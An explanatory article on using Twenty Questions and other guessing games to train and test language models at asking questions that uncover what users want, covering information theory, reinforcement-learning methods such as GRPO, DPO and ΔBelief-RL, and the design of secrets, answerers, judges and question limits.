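# Twenty Questions and other guessing games as training for finding out what users want

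## Guessing games, hidden intent and the measures used in both

Twenty Questions is a parlour game in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. Since about 2023, AI researchers have used it and similar games, such as guessing a city, to test and train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are usually interested in the games as an easy way to practise asking questions. People who ask a chatbot for help tend to leave out much of what they want, and a model that asks good questions could find out the rest. It is much less certain whether the practice helps with real users. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and it comes largely from small models and from simulated users, which are language models that play a person with a given profile or goal.

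### What the game and a vague request have in common

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) includes an example game of Twenty Questions that ends after four questions. The guesser learns that the answer is not an animal, is an inanimate object and belongs outdoors, and then correctly guesses that it is a river.

Suppose a user writes to a travel assistant, "Book me a long weekend in May, somewhere warm." The user has 600 euros to spend, hates early flights and is bringing a four-year-old, but has mentioned none of this. The assistant will probably book the wrong trip if it books at once, but it has a fair chance of proposing something the user will like if it first asks about the budget and who is travelling.

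| | Twenty Questions | Booking the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden at the start | a river | budget, companions, dislikes |
| A question | Is it an animal? | Who is travelling with you? |
| An answer | No | My daughter, who is four |
| The final act | a guess | a proposed booking |
| The score | right or wrong | how well the trip suits the user |

The questioner asks the questions and makes the final guess or recommendation. In the game, it has to identify a secret known to the answerer, who replies to its questions. A judge, usually a model or a simple program, decides whether the questioner has succeeded. Instead of a secret, the traveller has an intent, which consists of the goals, constraints and preferences behind the request, including those left unsaid.

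*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the structure. A questioner tries to uncover a target *y*. At each step, the questioner chooses an action, which may depend on everything said so far, and gets an observation back. A score at the end records whether the questioner uncovered *y*. The target can be a word, a scientific hypothesis or a user's preference, although a preference, unlike a secret word, may be unclear even to the person who holds it. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a doctor's work fits too. The target is the patient's condition, the questions are symptoms to ask about and tests to order, and each result changes which test is worth ordering next. A fixed questionnaire does badly at all of these tasks because the best next question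 depends on the earlier answers.

### Why developers want a stand-in

Training and testing a dialogue system with real users is slow and expensive. Studies with human participants are the accepted standard for judging such systems, but their cost is a main reason Abdulhai and colleagues give for building simulated tasks. Training needs far more conversations than testing does. In an early experiment, *Playing 20 Question Game with Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained their questioner for up to two million steps, and few companies could ask customers that many poor questions. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2018) add in *Learning-to-Ask* that testing on live players spoils the game for them.

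A user's satisfaction is also hard to check, because a traveller may accept a booking out of impatience and regret it later. A guess is either right or wrong, and a few lines of code can check it. In *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games*, Zhang, Lu and Jaitly (2023) counted a game as won when the questioner's text contained the exact name of the secret.

Another reason to use games is that a model can often do well on realistic tasks without asking anything. MediQ is a medical test in which the model starts with incomplete information about a patient and may ask for more. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a mid-sized model chose the right answer in roughly 60–70% of cases from the opening information alone. A good MediQ score is therefore weak evidence that the model asks good questions. In a game with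 several hundred possible secrets and no opening clue, a model that asks nothing almost always loses.

A proxy task is one that researchers train or measure in place of the task that matters. Zhang and colleagues called the game a "surrogate problem" for eliciting what a user means. Using a game this way relies on transfer, which is improvement on a kind of task that was absent from training. Abdulhai and colleagues instead present their games as a way to compare training methods, and they warn that a simulated speaker can behave very differently from a person.

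### How a model learns from games

A language model writes text in small pieces, each a word or part of one. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute the probabilities, so that some continuations become more likely than others.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to take the actions that earned more reward. An episode is one complete game. The policy is the rule that picks the next question based on the conversation so far, which here is the language model itself. A developer can give one score at the end for winning or losing (an outcome reward) or score individual questions along the way (turn rewards).

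Before that stage, developers usually train the model to imitate good games, a step called supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Auzina and colleagues, for example, started with 8,918 turns of play by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. This step helps because reinforcement learning strengthens behavior the model already shows occasionally, so it has nothing to strengthen in a model that never wins. Zhang and colleagues dealt with the same limit by restricting reinforcement learning to 209 secrets that at least one existing model had guessed.

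Much of the recent work uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method scores each attempt against the average of its own group. Suppose a questioner plays 16 games for the same secret, the group size in Auzina and colleagues' training, and wins 4 of them. With 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Then:

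advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

This comes to about +1.7 for a win and −0.6 for a loss. Training makes the questions in the winning games more probable and those in the losing games less probable. An extra term usually keeps the model close to where it started.

Older methods train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect at each point, which takes a lot of compute for large models. GRPO has no such network and compares each attempt only with the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with many more attempts per task for this reason. The choice of secrets also matters, because if the model loses all 16 games in a group, or wins all 16, each attempt's reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards.

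### Entropy and expected information gain

Information theory offers a way to measure how much better one question is than another. It starts from a model's beliefs, which are the probabilities it assigns to candidate answers at a given point in the conversation. Entropy measures how uncertain these beliefs are as a whole. A candidate with probability *p* contributes −*p* log₂ *p*, and the sum over all candidates is the entropy in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and sixteen equally likely candidates have an entropy of log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

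The expected information gain of a question is the average drop in entropy that its answer will bring. It equals the current entropy minus the average entropy that would remain after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. The example below assumes 16 equally likely secrets and truthful answers.

| "Yes" fits / "no" fits | Bits left after "yes" | Bits left after "no" | Average left | Expected gain |
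|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 bit |
| 4 / 12 | 2 | 3.58 | 3.19 | 0.81 bits |
| 1 / 15 (naming one item) | 0 | 3.91 | 3.66 | 0.34 bits |

Naming one of the 16 items identifies the secret if the answer is "yes", but that happens only one time in 16. A questioner that halves the field each time always knows the secret after 4 questions, while one that names items in turn needs 8.4 on average and 15 at worst. A question that splits the items 4/12 is only a little less informative than an even split, so a questioner can use fairly uneven splits.

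Gains add up over a game, so twenty perfect halvings yield 20 bits, enough to separate 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, items. That is more than the number of words in most dictionaries. Two mathematicians on the Polish television version of the game asked about the word's position in the alphabet, halving the range each time. They could hardly lose, and the broadcaster reportedly dropped the show. The river game had only three yes/no answers, which carry at most 3 bits, enough to separate eight equally likely things. The guess was therefore either lucky or drew on some idea of which secrets are common.

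Answers are often unreliable or a matter of opinion, and then an even split is no longer enough. An equivalent form of the definition handles this case by taking the uncertainty about the answer and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if one already knew the secret. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which the secret is a man born in the twentieth century and the candidates include Barack Obama and Elvis Presley. In the paper's made-up figures, the answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Only 0.17 bits would remain for someone who knew the name, so the question gains 0.80. Whether the man prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but knowing that the secret is Obama would hardly help anyone answer, so 0.88 bits would remain and the gain is only 0.01.

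The same calculation applies to finding out what users want. Asking "Do you want a nice hotel?" yields almost no information, since nearly every traveller says yes. Choudhury and colleagues use the same procedure for Twenty Questions and for working out a user's taste in films. The model proposes several questions, and the program estimates the expected information gain of each and asks the user the one with the highest estimate. Kriz and colleagues instead use information gain as a reward in training, so that the model learns to ask informative questions without calculating the gain.

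Any such number depends on the beliefs used to calculate it. Choudhury and colleagues use the same language model to generate the candidates and ask the questions. They found the model heavily overconfident in a few candidates, so their program removes those that contradict earlier answers and gives the rest equal weight. Kriz and colleagues fix the list of candidates in advance and use a separate, larger model to estimate how each would be answered. A fixed list is easy to write for a game but much harder for travellers' intents. The measure also covers only the next question, so it can undervalue one that reveals little but makes a much better question possible.

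Researchers can also track entropy throughout a game, as Huang and colleagues did in 2026 with a range of models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Uncertainty generally fell at first, then often levelled off because the models had trouble telling the last few similar candidates apart. Although the game was by then an old test for language models, it still separated strong ones from weak ones.

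### From the parlour to language models

People were playing Twenty Questions by the 1780s, when the writer Hannah More described teaching it at a London dinner party. In 1901 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used it to show how a few well-chosen hypotheses can achieve as much as many careless ones. The game became a radio quiz in the United States in 1946 and in Britain a year later.

In 1988 Robin Burgener created 20Q, a program that plays the questioner and later became a popular handheld toy. It keeps a table of how strongly each object goes with each question and updates the table from players' replies. Because it weighs all the answers together, it can still guess "horse" after a player wrongly says the object is not an animal. Akinator, which the French company Elokence released in 2007, similarly guesses characters and celebrities and also learns from past games, though the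 company has not published its method.

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to Twenty Questions before they applied large language models to it. Zhao and Eskenazi (2016), in *Towards End-to-End Learning for Dialog State Tracking and Management*, treated the game as a stand-in for practical conversations such as booking a flight. They trained a questioner on a simulated answerer to identify one of 100 famous people using 31 ready-made questions.

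Two larger experiments in 2018 compared a trained questioner with rules based on entropy. Chen and colleagues' questioner won 85% of simulated games when the secret was one of 500 people, against 52% for the entropy rule. With 10,440 people, the figures were 62% and 29%. Hu and colleagues found no such advantage in simulated games with 1,000 people. Their questioner won 94% of games, and an entropy-based system that had been running in a commercial product for over a year won about 95%. The results probably differ partly because Chen and colleagues' entropy rule was easier to beat. They built it themselves, and more than half of the entries in their smaller table of facts were missing.

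Hu and colleagues then had real people answer the questions, in 1,000 games for each system. The trained questioner won 75.9% and the entropy-based system 71.3%, a gap a little larger than chance would usually produce. The drop from the simulation is much bigger than the gap between the systems. Real players make mistakes. When the secret was Donald Trump, some answered "no" or "unknown" when asked whether the person was the American president.

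All of these programs picked their questions from a fixed list, whereas a language model can write its own about any subject. In 2023, researchers began to test these models with the game in earnest. Zhang and colleagues, at Apple, assembled 500 everyday things and 500 celebrities and had GPT-3.5 answer the questions. On a subset of 30 things, OpenAI's GPT-4 won 49% of its games and human volunteers won 24%; on 30 celebrities, the figures were 59% and 31%. The comparison is rough because the volunteers were unpaid and played only about 200 games in all, and because a model may have an edge when another model with similar knowledge gives the answers.

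The same experiment tried both kinds of training on Vicuna, a small open model. On secrets kept out of training, the version with 7 billion parameters won 9% of its games at first. It won 23% after imitating games that GPT-3.5 had won, and 26% after further training with reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from imitation. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable on secrets it could already guess sometimes, and added few new ones.

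## Building the secrets, answerer, judge and question limit

To train a questioner on a guessing game, a developer has to choose the secrets, an answerer, a judge and a limit on the number of questions. These choices depend on each other. For example, the questioner needs more questions if the list of secrets is longer or the answerer makes mistakes.

### Two games from LMRL Gym

Several later projects adapt two games from LMRL Gym, the benchmark by Abdulhai and colleagues. In its Twenty Questions, the secret is one of 158 objects from 17 categories. In Guess My City, the secret comes from a list of 100 of the world's most populous cities. The questioner may ask open questions, such as what people there like to eat, but the answerer must not give away the name of the city or its country.

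Both games take away one point for every question that fails to name the secret. The total reward is 0 for a correct guess on the first question and −20 for a loss. A win on the seventh question scores −6, and a win on the twentieth scores −19, only one point better than a loss.

To produce training conversations, Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play both sides of 1,000 games. They then trained two smaller models on the results, a questioner and an answerer, and had them play another 100,000 games. The smaller models were GPT-2 medium according to the paper's main text, but FLAN-T5-XL according to its appendix. The questioner won 31% of the Twenty Questions conversations and 53% of the city-guessing ones. Developers can train a new questioner on this fixed collection or have it play live against the small answerer.

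The small answerer takes little compute to run, but it learned to answer from GPT-3.5. This may favor related models. GPT-4, given only a few examples in its prompt, beat all the trained models on these two games, though it did worse than the best of them on most of the benchmark's tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues think the most likely reason is where the conversations came from.

### Choosing and dividing the secrets

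According to Auzina and colleagues, only two earlier projects had trained a language model on Twenty Questions through live play. Both used 157 words, probably the LMRL Gym list, and kept none aside for testing. A model can memorize a list that short and then identify any word on it with eight well-chosen questions, because picking out one of 157 equally likely words takes log₂ 157, or 7.3 bits. A high win rate on the same words is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on others.

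Auzina and colleagues instead divided their words into four sets: 341 for demonstrations, 1,000 for reinforcement learning, 198 for validation and 433 for the final test. Developers use the validation words to compare settings, because choosing the settings that happened to suit the test words would make the final score too high. The paper's appendix lists 238 validation words and 487 test words, with no explanation for the difference.

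The words came from the 10,000 most common English nouns. A language model first removed those unsuitable for the game. Gemini 2.0 Flash then played 32 games for each remaining word, and the researchers dropped every word it never guessed, which left 4,678. For reinforcement learning, they picked 1,000 words that were neither too easy nor too hard for their questioner after it had been trained to imitate the demonstrations, because the model learns nothing from a group of games that are all wins or all losses.

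The resulting game is hard. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter questioner won 5% of its test games, and the 1.7-billion-parameter one won none. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, won 14%.

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, used GPT-4o-mini to write their secrets, which include people, historical events and scientific concepts. They also used it to sort the 1,499 training secrets into 477 easy, 726 medium and 296 hard ones. This takes much less computation than playing 32 games per word, but a secret rated easy may still be hard for a particular questioner. None of their 367 test secrets are in the training set or the LMRL Gym list, which they used as an additional test.

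A random split still leaves related words on both sides. If "fork" is in the training set and "spoon" in the test set, the questioner has already practised nearly all the questions it needs. Holding out whole categories, such as all tools or all birds, would be a stricter test. A small test set can also easily miss a real improvement. With one game per secret and a win rate around 25%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for 433 secrets and about 6 for 50.

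Developers also decide what to tell the questioner at the start. Tajwar and colleagues reveal the type of secret, for example that it is an item of clothing. Auzina and colleagues reveal only that it is a common English noun. If the 17 categories in LMRL Gym were equally large, naming the right one would supply 4.1 of the 7.3 bits needed to identify the secret. Naming the category may also make the game more realistic, since someone who wants help with a trip usually says that it is about a trip. Revealing the full list of candidates is a much bigger hint, because the questioner no longer has to think of possible answers itself.

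### A program or a language model as answerer

Tajwar and colleagues built ten groups of games to train models with a method they call PAPRIKA. These seven are closest to guessing a secret or working out what a user needs:

| Game | Training / test tasks | Turn limit | Who gives the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions | 1,499 / 367 | 20 | language model |
| Guess My City | 500 / 185 | 20 | language model |
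| Customer service | 628 / 200 | 20 | language model |
| Murder mystery | 203 / 50 | 20 | language model |
| Wordle | 1,515 / 800 | 6 | program |
| Mastermind | 1,000 / 500 | 12 | program |
| Battleship | 1,000 / 200 | 20 | program |

The other three groups, which include Minesweeper, also use a program. A program can give the feedback whenever a fixed rule determines what the feedback should be. In Mastermind, the secret is a four-digit code, and the program counts how many digits of a guess are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere. No simple rule covers every question a model might ask about a pair of gloves, so Tajwar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for Twenty Questions. They found that GPT-4o-mini could not give accurate feedback in Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word and learns which letters are right.

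Programs make mistakes too if the rule is poor. In one of the paper's Wordle examples, the secret is "toast" and the guess is "boost". The program reports that the second "o" in "boost" belongs in a different position, although "toast" has only one "o" and the first "o" in "boost" already matches it. The usual Wordle rule would mark the extra letter as absent. But this kind of error is consistent, so a developer can fix it permanently.

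A program can look up answers in a table of facts, but then the questioner cannot ask about anything the table leaves out. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) took nouns from WordNet, a database that records, for instance, that a chihuahua is a dog and a dog is a mammal. If the questioner may only ask whether the secret is a type of something, a program can look up every answer there. The 2018 experiments with celebrities also relied on tables and had the same drawback.

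A program can even play a user with preferences if the developer writes them as a formula. In the Movie Recommendation task by Badola and colleagues, a simulated user's liking for a film is a weighted sum of attributes such as pace and emotional intensity. The questioner asks ten questions like "would you prefer this film over that one?" and then picks one of 40 new films. The simulated user always answers consistently, which can't be expected of most people.

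The score in this task depends on both the questions and the final choice. When Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the questions and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the film, the score was 75.2%. With the roles swapped, it was 75.7%. A model being trained to ask better questions can therefore also raise its score by drawing better conclusions from the answers.

### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose an answerer gives the wrong reply to 10% of yes/no questions, at random. Even if a question splits the candidates evenly, so that its answer has an entropy of 1 bit, some of this uncertainty is only about whether the answerer will slip. Someone who already knew the secret would still face

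−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

of uncertainty about the reply. The question therefore yields at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and gathering 10 bits, enough to separate about 1,000 secrets, takes about 19 questions instead of 10.

| Wrong answers | Most bits per question | Questions for 10 bits | Chance that 10 answers are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.92 | 11 | 90% |
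| 5% | 0.71 | 14 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 | 35% |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 | 11% |

The third column is optimistic because it assumes a questioner that weighs all the answers together and allows for errors. The last column assumes a questioner that rules out every candidate that conflicts with an answer. A single wrong reply makes it discard the secret, and with 10% errors this happens within ten questions about two-thirds of the time.

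Mathematicians have studied guessing games with false answers since 1961, when Alfréd Rényi published a paper on them. Stanisław Ulam later rediscovered the problem and asked how many yes/no questions it takes to find one of a million objects if one answer may be a lie. In this Rényi–Ulam game, *n* questions about a given object can produce *n* + 1 strings of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. Different objects must not share a string, so 1,000,000 × (*n* + 1) can be at most 2ⁿ. The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 25, compared with 20 if all answers are true.

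So a single lie adds at least five questions. Language models are harder to handle because they can make more than one error, and their errors are unlikely to be random. A model that misunderstands a fact about the secret will probably get it wrong again if the questioner repeats the question. The questioner has to check the fact with a different question, for example by asking whether a city's people use rupees after the answerer has denied that it is in India. In the game by Auzina and colleagues, the answerer replies "Repeated" to a repeated question, and the questioner loses reward.

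### How consistently models answer

One part of Multi-Turn Puzzles, by Badola and colleagues, tests consistency directly by reversing the roles in Twenty Questions. The tested model picks a secret from a list of 80 to 100 words and answers questions from a program. The program sometimes asks about things that earlier answers have settled, and the model loses if it contradicts itself even once. Because the model only answers questions, a good score on this part is not evidence that it asks good ones.

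Gemini 2.0 Pro stayed consistent in 95.5% of games, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 91.2% and the cheapest version, Flash-Lite, in 82.5%. If a game lasted ten answers, Flash-Lite's rate would mean about one contradiction in every 50 answers. Newer models may well do better, but the test was fairly easy because the models were given a list of each word's attributes. It also missed wrong answers that were consistent with earlier ones.

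The sample games that Auzina and colleagues print contain several errors. In one, the secret is the Indian city of Ujjain. The answerer, a 14-billion-parameter model, answers that the city is not in India and then, in its next reply, that it is in central India. In two games with the secret "honeycrisp", a kind of apple, the same answerer replies "yes" to one questioner and "no" to another when asked whether it is a red apple. Both questions also named other varieties as examples, which may have caused the conflicting answers.

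The worst case comes from customer service, where a much larger model played the customer. The customer's car shakes because of a worn engine mount, but the questioner uses seventeen of its twenty turns on the make and model. In the answers, the car is a Honda, then a Toyota Corolla, then a Honda again, and later a Toyota Camry and a Honda Accord. The scenario never mentions the make, so the answerer had to invent one. The instructions in the paper include the current question but none of the answerer's earlier replies, which may be why its answers kept changing. A fuller description and a record of past answers would probably have prevented most of this.

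These games show how answerers can fail, but not how often. Auzina and colleagues also checked whether their trained questioner had adapted to one answerer's quirks. It won about 36% of games with the answerer from training, 38% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 31% with the larger Qwen3-235B. Those rates were about 22, 21 and 14 percentage points higher than the same model's before reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement carried over. A questioner that had adapted to mistakes all three answerers share could still pass this test.

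### The judge and the question limit

The judge should be as simple as the game allows, because its mistakes become errors in the reward. Apple's experiment used an exact-name match. Abdulhai and colleagues used software that labels parts of speech, and accepted a guess only if the secret was its only noun and came at the end. Rules like these take little compute but can reject a correct guess over its wording.

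Language models are more flexible about spelling and synonyms. The judge in Guess My City by Tajwar and colleagues accepts both Kiev and Kyiv. But their answerer sometimes announced a win when the questioner had not guessed the secret, so they have GPT-4o-mini check the claim in a separate conversation and discard games that fail the check. This reduced false wins but did not eliminate them.

Auzina and colleagues have one model answer and judge in the same reply. The game ends as soon as a question mentions the secret, even as one example among several, which rewards a questioner for packing many guesses into one question. Developers have to decide how to handle borderline cases in advance, whichever judge they choose. Auzina and colleagues accept "laugh" for "laughter", whereas Tajwar and colleagues reject "engineer" when the secret is software engineering.

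The question limit should allow for wrong answers and for questions that split the remaining secrets unevenly. If 10% of answers are wrong, twenty yes-or-no questions yield at most 10.6 bits, enough to distinguish about 1,600 secrets, so even an ideal questioner could not reliably identify one of the 4,678 words in the list above. Open questions can yield much more information per answer. If the answerer says that a city is famous for Mozart, that rules out nearly every city in the world.

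Longer games take more computation, and the whole conversation has to fit within the amount of text a model can process at once. Auzina and colleagues therefore switched off their models' step-by-step reasoning. They trained with a limit of 20 questions but also tested with up to 50. Their questioner kept winning more games as the limit rose, so it lost some of the 20-question games only because it ran out of questions.

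### A small game and its cost

A developer with a modest budget could start from a specification like this one:

- **Secrets:** 1,000 everyday objects in 40 categories of 25. Six whole categories (150 objects) form one test set. The other 850 objects split at random into 100 for demonstrations, 500 for reinforcement learning, 100 for validation and 150 for a second test set.
- **Opening hint:** the questioner learns that the secret is an everyday object, but sees neither the category nor the list.
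- **Turns:** at most 20. On each turn, the questioner asks one yes/no question or names one object as its guess. A wrong guess uses up the turn.
- **Answerer:** a language model that sees the secret, a short description of it and all earlier questions and answers. It replies "yes", "no" or "unclear".
- **Judge:** a program that compares each guess with a list of accepted names for the secret.
- **Check before training:** a person reads 300 of the answerer's replies. If more than 15 are wrong, the developer improves the descriptions or tries another model.

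Telling apart a thousand equally likely secrets takes about 10 bits. If 5% of the answers are wrong, this takes at least 14 questions, which leaves six of the 20 turns for poor splits and wrong guesses. If 10% are wrong, only one turn is left.

Each question in this game takes two model calls, one to ask it and one to answer it. The program checks guesses without a model call, so a full game needs at most 40 calls. The table compares this with other arrangements, using groups of 16 games per secret, as Auzina and colleagues did in training.

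| Arrangement | Calls in a 20-turn game | Calls for 16 games |
|---|---|---|
| A model asks; a program answers and judges | 20 | 320 |
| One model asks, another answers; a program or the answerer judges | 40 | 640 |
| Separate calls to ask, answer and judge on every turn | 60 | 960 |

Playing 16 games for each of the 500 training secrets would take up to 320,000 model calls, or 480,000 with a separate model as judge. Many games end early, though. The demonstration games that Auzina and colleagues used averaged about 16 turns, and at that length the total without a separate judge would be about 256,000 calls. The answerer may well account for most of the computation during play, because it is often the larger model. In their training, the answerer had 14 billion parameters, against 1.7 or 4 billion for the questioner, and needed its own graphics processor.

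## Rewarding and training the model that asks

A questioner may ask nineteen questions to win one game, so a developer has to decide how much credit each question deserves for the win. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In one game that Auzina and colleagues print, the secret is "honeycrisp", and the answer to the tenth question shows that the fruit is an apple, a pear or an orange. Five of the next six questions ask about fruits already ruled out, such as bananas and grapes, but the questioner still wins on turn 19. If the developer rewards only the win, training strengthens those five wasted questions as much as the tenth.

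These errors average out only over a large number of games, as useful questions turn up more often in wins. Suppose a certain opening question raises the chance of winning from 25% to 35%. If half of a group of 16 games start with it, those eight games will contain 0.8 more wins than the other eight on average, but chance alone typically moves the difference by about 1.8 wins. It would take about 166 games with the question and as many without it for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. Later questions are even harder to judge this way, because the same wording rarely comes up twice in the same situation.

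### Comparing better and worse conversations

PAPRIKA, the method of Tajwar and colleagues, compares whole games rather than grading individual questions. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, played most training tasks 20 times, with settings that made its choices unusually varied. For each task, the researchers paired the game that succeeded in the fewest turns with one that failed or took much longer. They picked the second game at random, rather than always taking the worst, to keep the data varied. After filtering, they had 17,181 games for the model to imitate and 5,260 pairs across ten groups of tasks.

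The model first imitates the successful games and then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimization, or DPO. This method makes preferred text more probable relative to rejected text, without a separate model to score either. Tajwar and colleagues use a version for conversations:

margin = β × (sum of log probability ratios in the better game − the same sum in the worse game)

loss = −log σ(margin)

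Each ratio compares the probability the model now gives a question with the probability it gave before this training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the scale. The loss counts only the questioner's words, so the model does not learn to predict the answerer's replies. Suppose β is 0.1 and the sums are +3 for the better game and −2 for the worse one. The margin is then 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start, when both sums were zero.

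This solves part of the credit problem by itself. If both games open with exactly the same question, its ratio appears in both sums and cancels, so the comparison affects only what comes after. But once the games diverge, the comparison reinforces every question in the better game equally, including the wasted ones.

DPO can also lower the probability of the better game, as long as it lowers the probability of the worse game more. Sums of −1 and −6 give the same margin as the +3 and −2 above. Tajwar and colleagues therefore add an imitation loss on the better game, weighted equally with the DPO loss. They chose DPO mainly because it takes less computation than live reinforcement learning and lets one set of machines play the games while another updates the model. They expect live reinforcement learning would work better.

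Playing the games took more of the researchers' computing time than updating the model, so the choice of secrets mattered. Their curriculum favors secrets with a high coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the score divided by its average. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, the coefficient is 3 for a secret that the questioner guesses in 10% of games, 1 at 50%, and 0 if it always wins. The curriculum therefore favors hard secrets that the model can sometimes guess. For Twenty Questions, the researchers based the score on the number of turns, which also separates quick wins from slow ones.

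Measuring this for every secret would use up the games that the curriculum is supposed to save. The program instead keeps one estimate for each group of secrets (easy, medium and hard). It adds a bonus to the estimates for groups it has rarely tried, picks the group with the highest total, and draws a secret from it at random. Over three rounds of 250 secrets, with 20 games each, this beat a purely random choice by 1.4% in average success and by 3.3% in the share of secrets that the model guessed at least once in four games. A developer with a small budget could reasonably leave the curriculum out at first.

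Training on all ten groups raised the average success rate on new tasks of the same kinds by 47% of its original value. The model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, which matters for training a general assistant this way.

A year earlier, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, had applied DPO to single questions. They gave Llama 2-Chat 7B a list of eight candidates and had it propose questions until one split the remaining candidates evenly. The same model estimated the answer to each question for each candidate. They then paired the question that produced the even split with a rejected question whose expected information gain was below 0.8 bits, and collected 55,000 such pairs. With eight candidates left, a 2/6 split gains 0.81 bits, just above the threshold, so the rejected opening questions were mostly ones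 that singled out one candidate or separated none.

This method scores each question by how evenly it splits the remaining possibilities, so games don't have to be played to the end. On everyday things from categories absent from training, the share of games won rose from 51.1% to 61.1%, and the average number of questions in won games fell from 7.5 to 5.2. With celebrities, the share of wins barely changed (71.1% to 72.2%), but wins took about two and a half fewer questions. Training the model only to imitate even splits lowered its win rate on things to 42.2%, so the contrast with poor questions was essential.

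The method depends on a short, closed list. Mazzaccara and colleagues treated all candidates as equally likely and assumed that the model would remember which ones had been ruled out. With 29 candidates of mixed kinds, the model still won more games after training (31.0%) than before (17.2%), although its questions were slightly less informative on average.

### One score for the whole conversation

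*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced StarPO, which applies live reinforcement learning to a conversation as a single unit. In its GRPO form, StarPO adds up the rewards in each attempt and assigns the resulting advantage to every word the model wrote. StarPO is simple and makes no assumptions about which questions are good, so later researchers often use it as a baseline.

Wang and colleagues did not include guessing games in their tests. They trained models of 0.5 billion parameters on small puzzles and one of 3 billion on a simulated shopping site. The puzzle models often improved at first, then collapsed into repeating a few stock phrases, which the researchers called the Echo Trap. A narrowing spread of rewards within groups was often an early sign. In one run on a game about crossing a slippery grid, the spread dropped at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step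 90. A developer training on Twenty Questions can track the same spread with little extra work.

Training only on the starting positions with the most varied results delayed the collapse. In the grid game, keeping the more varied half prevented it when the model was trained with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network. The benefit with GRPO was modest. Wang and colleagues also found that when the reward depended only on success, models wrote reasoning that did not match the actual state of the game. They concluded that long tasks need finer-grained rewards.

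### Rewarding a rise in belief

Auzina and colleagues published such a reward in February 2026. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, uses a fact that the developer knows and the questioner does not, namely the secret. After each answer, the program takes the conversation so far, adds the words "Is the secret" and then the secret itself, and reads off the probability that the questioner's network gives to the secret's name. This is the model's belief in the true secret, *b*. The model does not have to write anything, and the added words never appear in the game. The turn reward starts from the change in the logarithm of this belief:

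ΔBelief = log *b* (after the answer) − log *b* (before the question)

Suppose the belief rises from 0.001 to 0.004 and then to 0.02.

| | Belief in the secret | ΔBelief | After weighting by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.001 | | |
| After question 1 | 0.004 | log 4 = 1.39 | 0.139 |
| After question 2 | 0.02 | log 5 = 1.61 | 0.161 |

The first question adds 0.003 to the belief and the second adds 0.016, but they earn similar rewards because the logarithm measures proportional change. This suits a guessing game, where early questions cut thousands of candidates to hundreds but still leave each one improbable.

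If a questioner updated its beliefs perfectly, its average ΔBelief reward over all possible secrets would equal the expected information gain, in units where one bit is 0.69. With 16 equally likely candidates and truthful answers, an even split always gives a reward of 0.69. Naming one item gives 2.77 if the guess is right and 0.06 if it is wrong, or 0.23 on average. In a single game, a lucky guess can therefore receive a much larger reward than an even split.

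Language models do not update perfectly, so Auzina and colleagues checked the signal before training on it. They had Qwen3 models, the family they would later train, read games played by DeepSeek-V3.2. Belief in the secret generally rose over a game, and rose more in games that ended in a win. They also had questioners propose eight questions per turn, obtained an answer to each, and continued with the one that raised the belief most. This increased the success rate of all three models tested, which indicates that questions with a high ΔBelief tend to help. The method cannot be used in a real game because choosing the question requires knowing the secret.

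The full reward for a turn is:

reward = outcome + 0.1 × max(ΔBelief, 0) + penalties

A win is worth 2 points, which the program passes back to each turn of the game. The model loses 1 point for a repeated question, 5 for an invalid one and 0.05 for each turn. The turn penalty did more to stabilize training than the other penalties.

The program then compares the reward for each question with the rewards for questions at the same turn in other games with the same secret, and gives every word of the question the resulting advantage. In a simplified group of four lost games, suppose the third questions have ΔBelief values of 1.6, 0.7, 0 and 0. Their advantages are about +1.56, +0.19, −0.87 and −0.87. StarPO would get no training signal from these four games if they differed only in their questions, since all of them ended in the same loss. The weight of 0.1 makes no difference in this group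 because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, but it does matter when a group includes both wins and losses.

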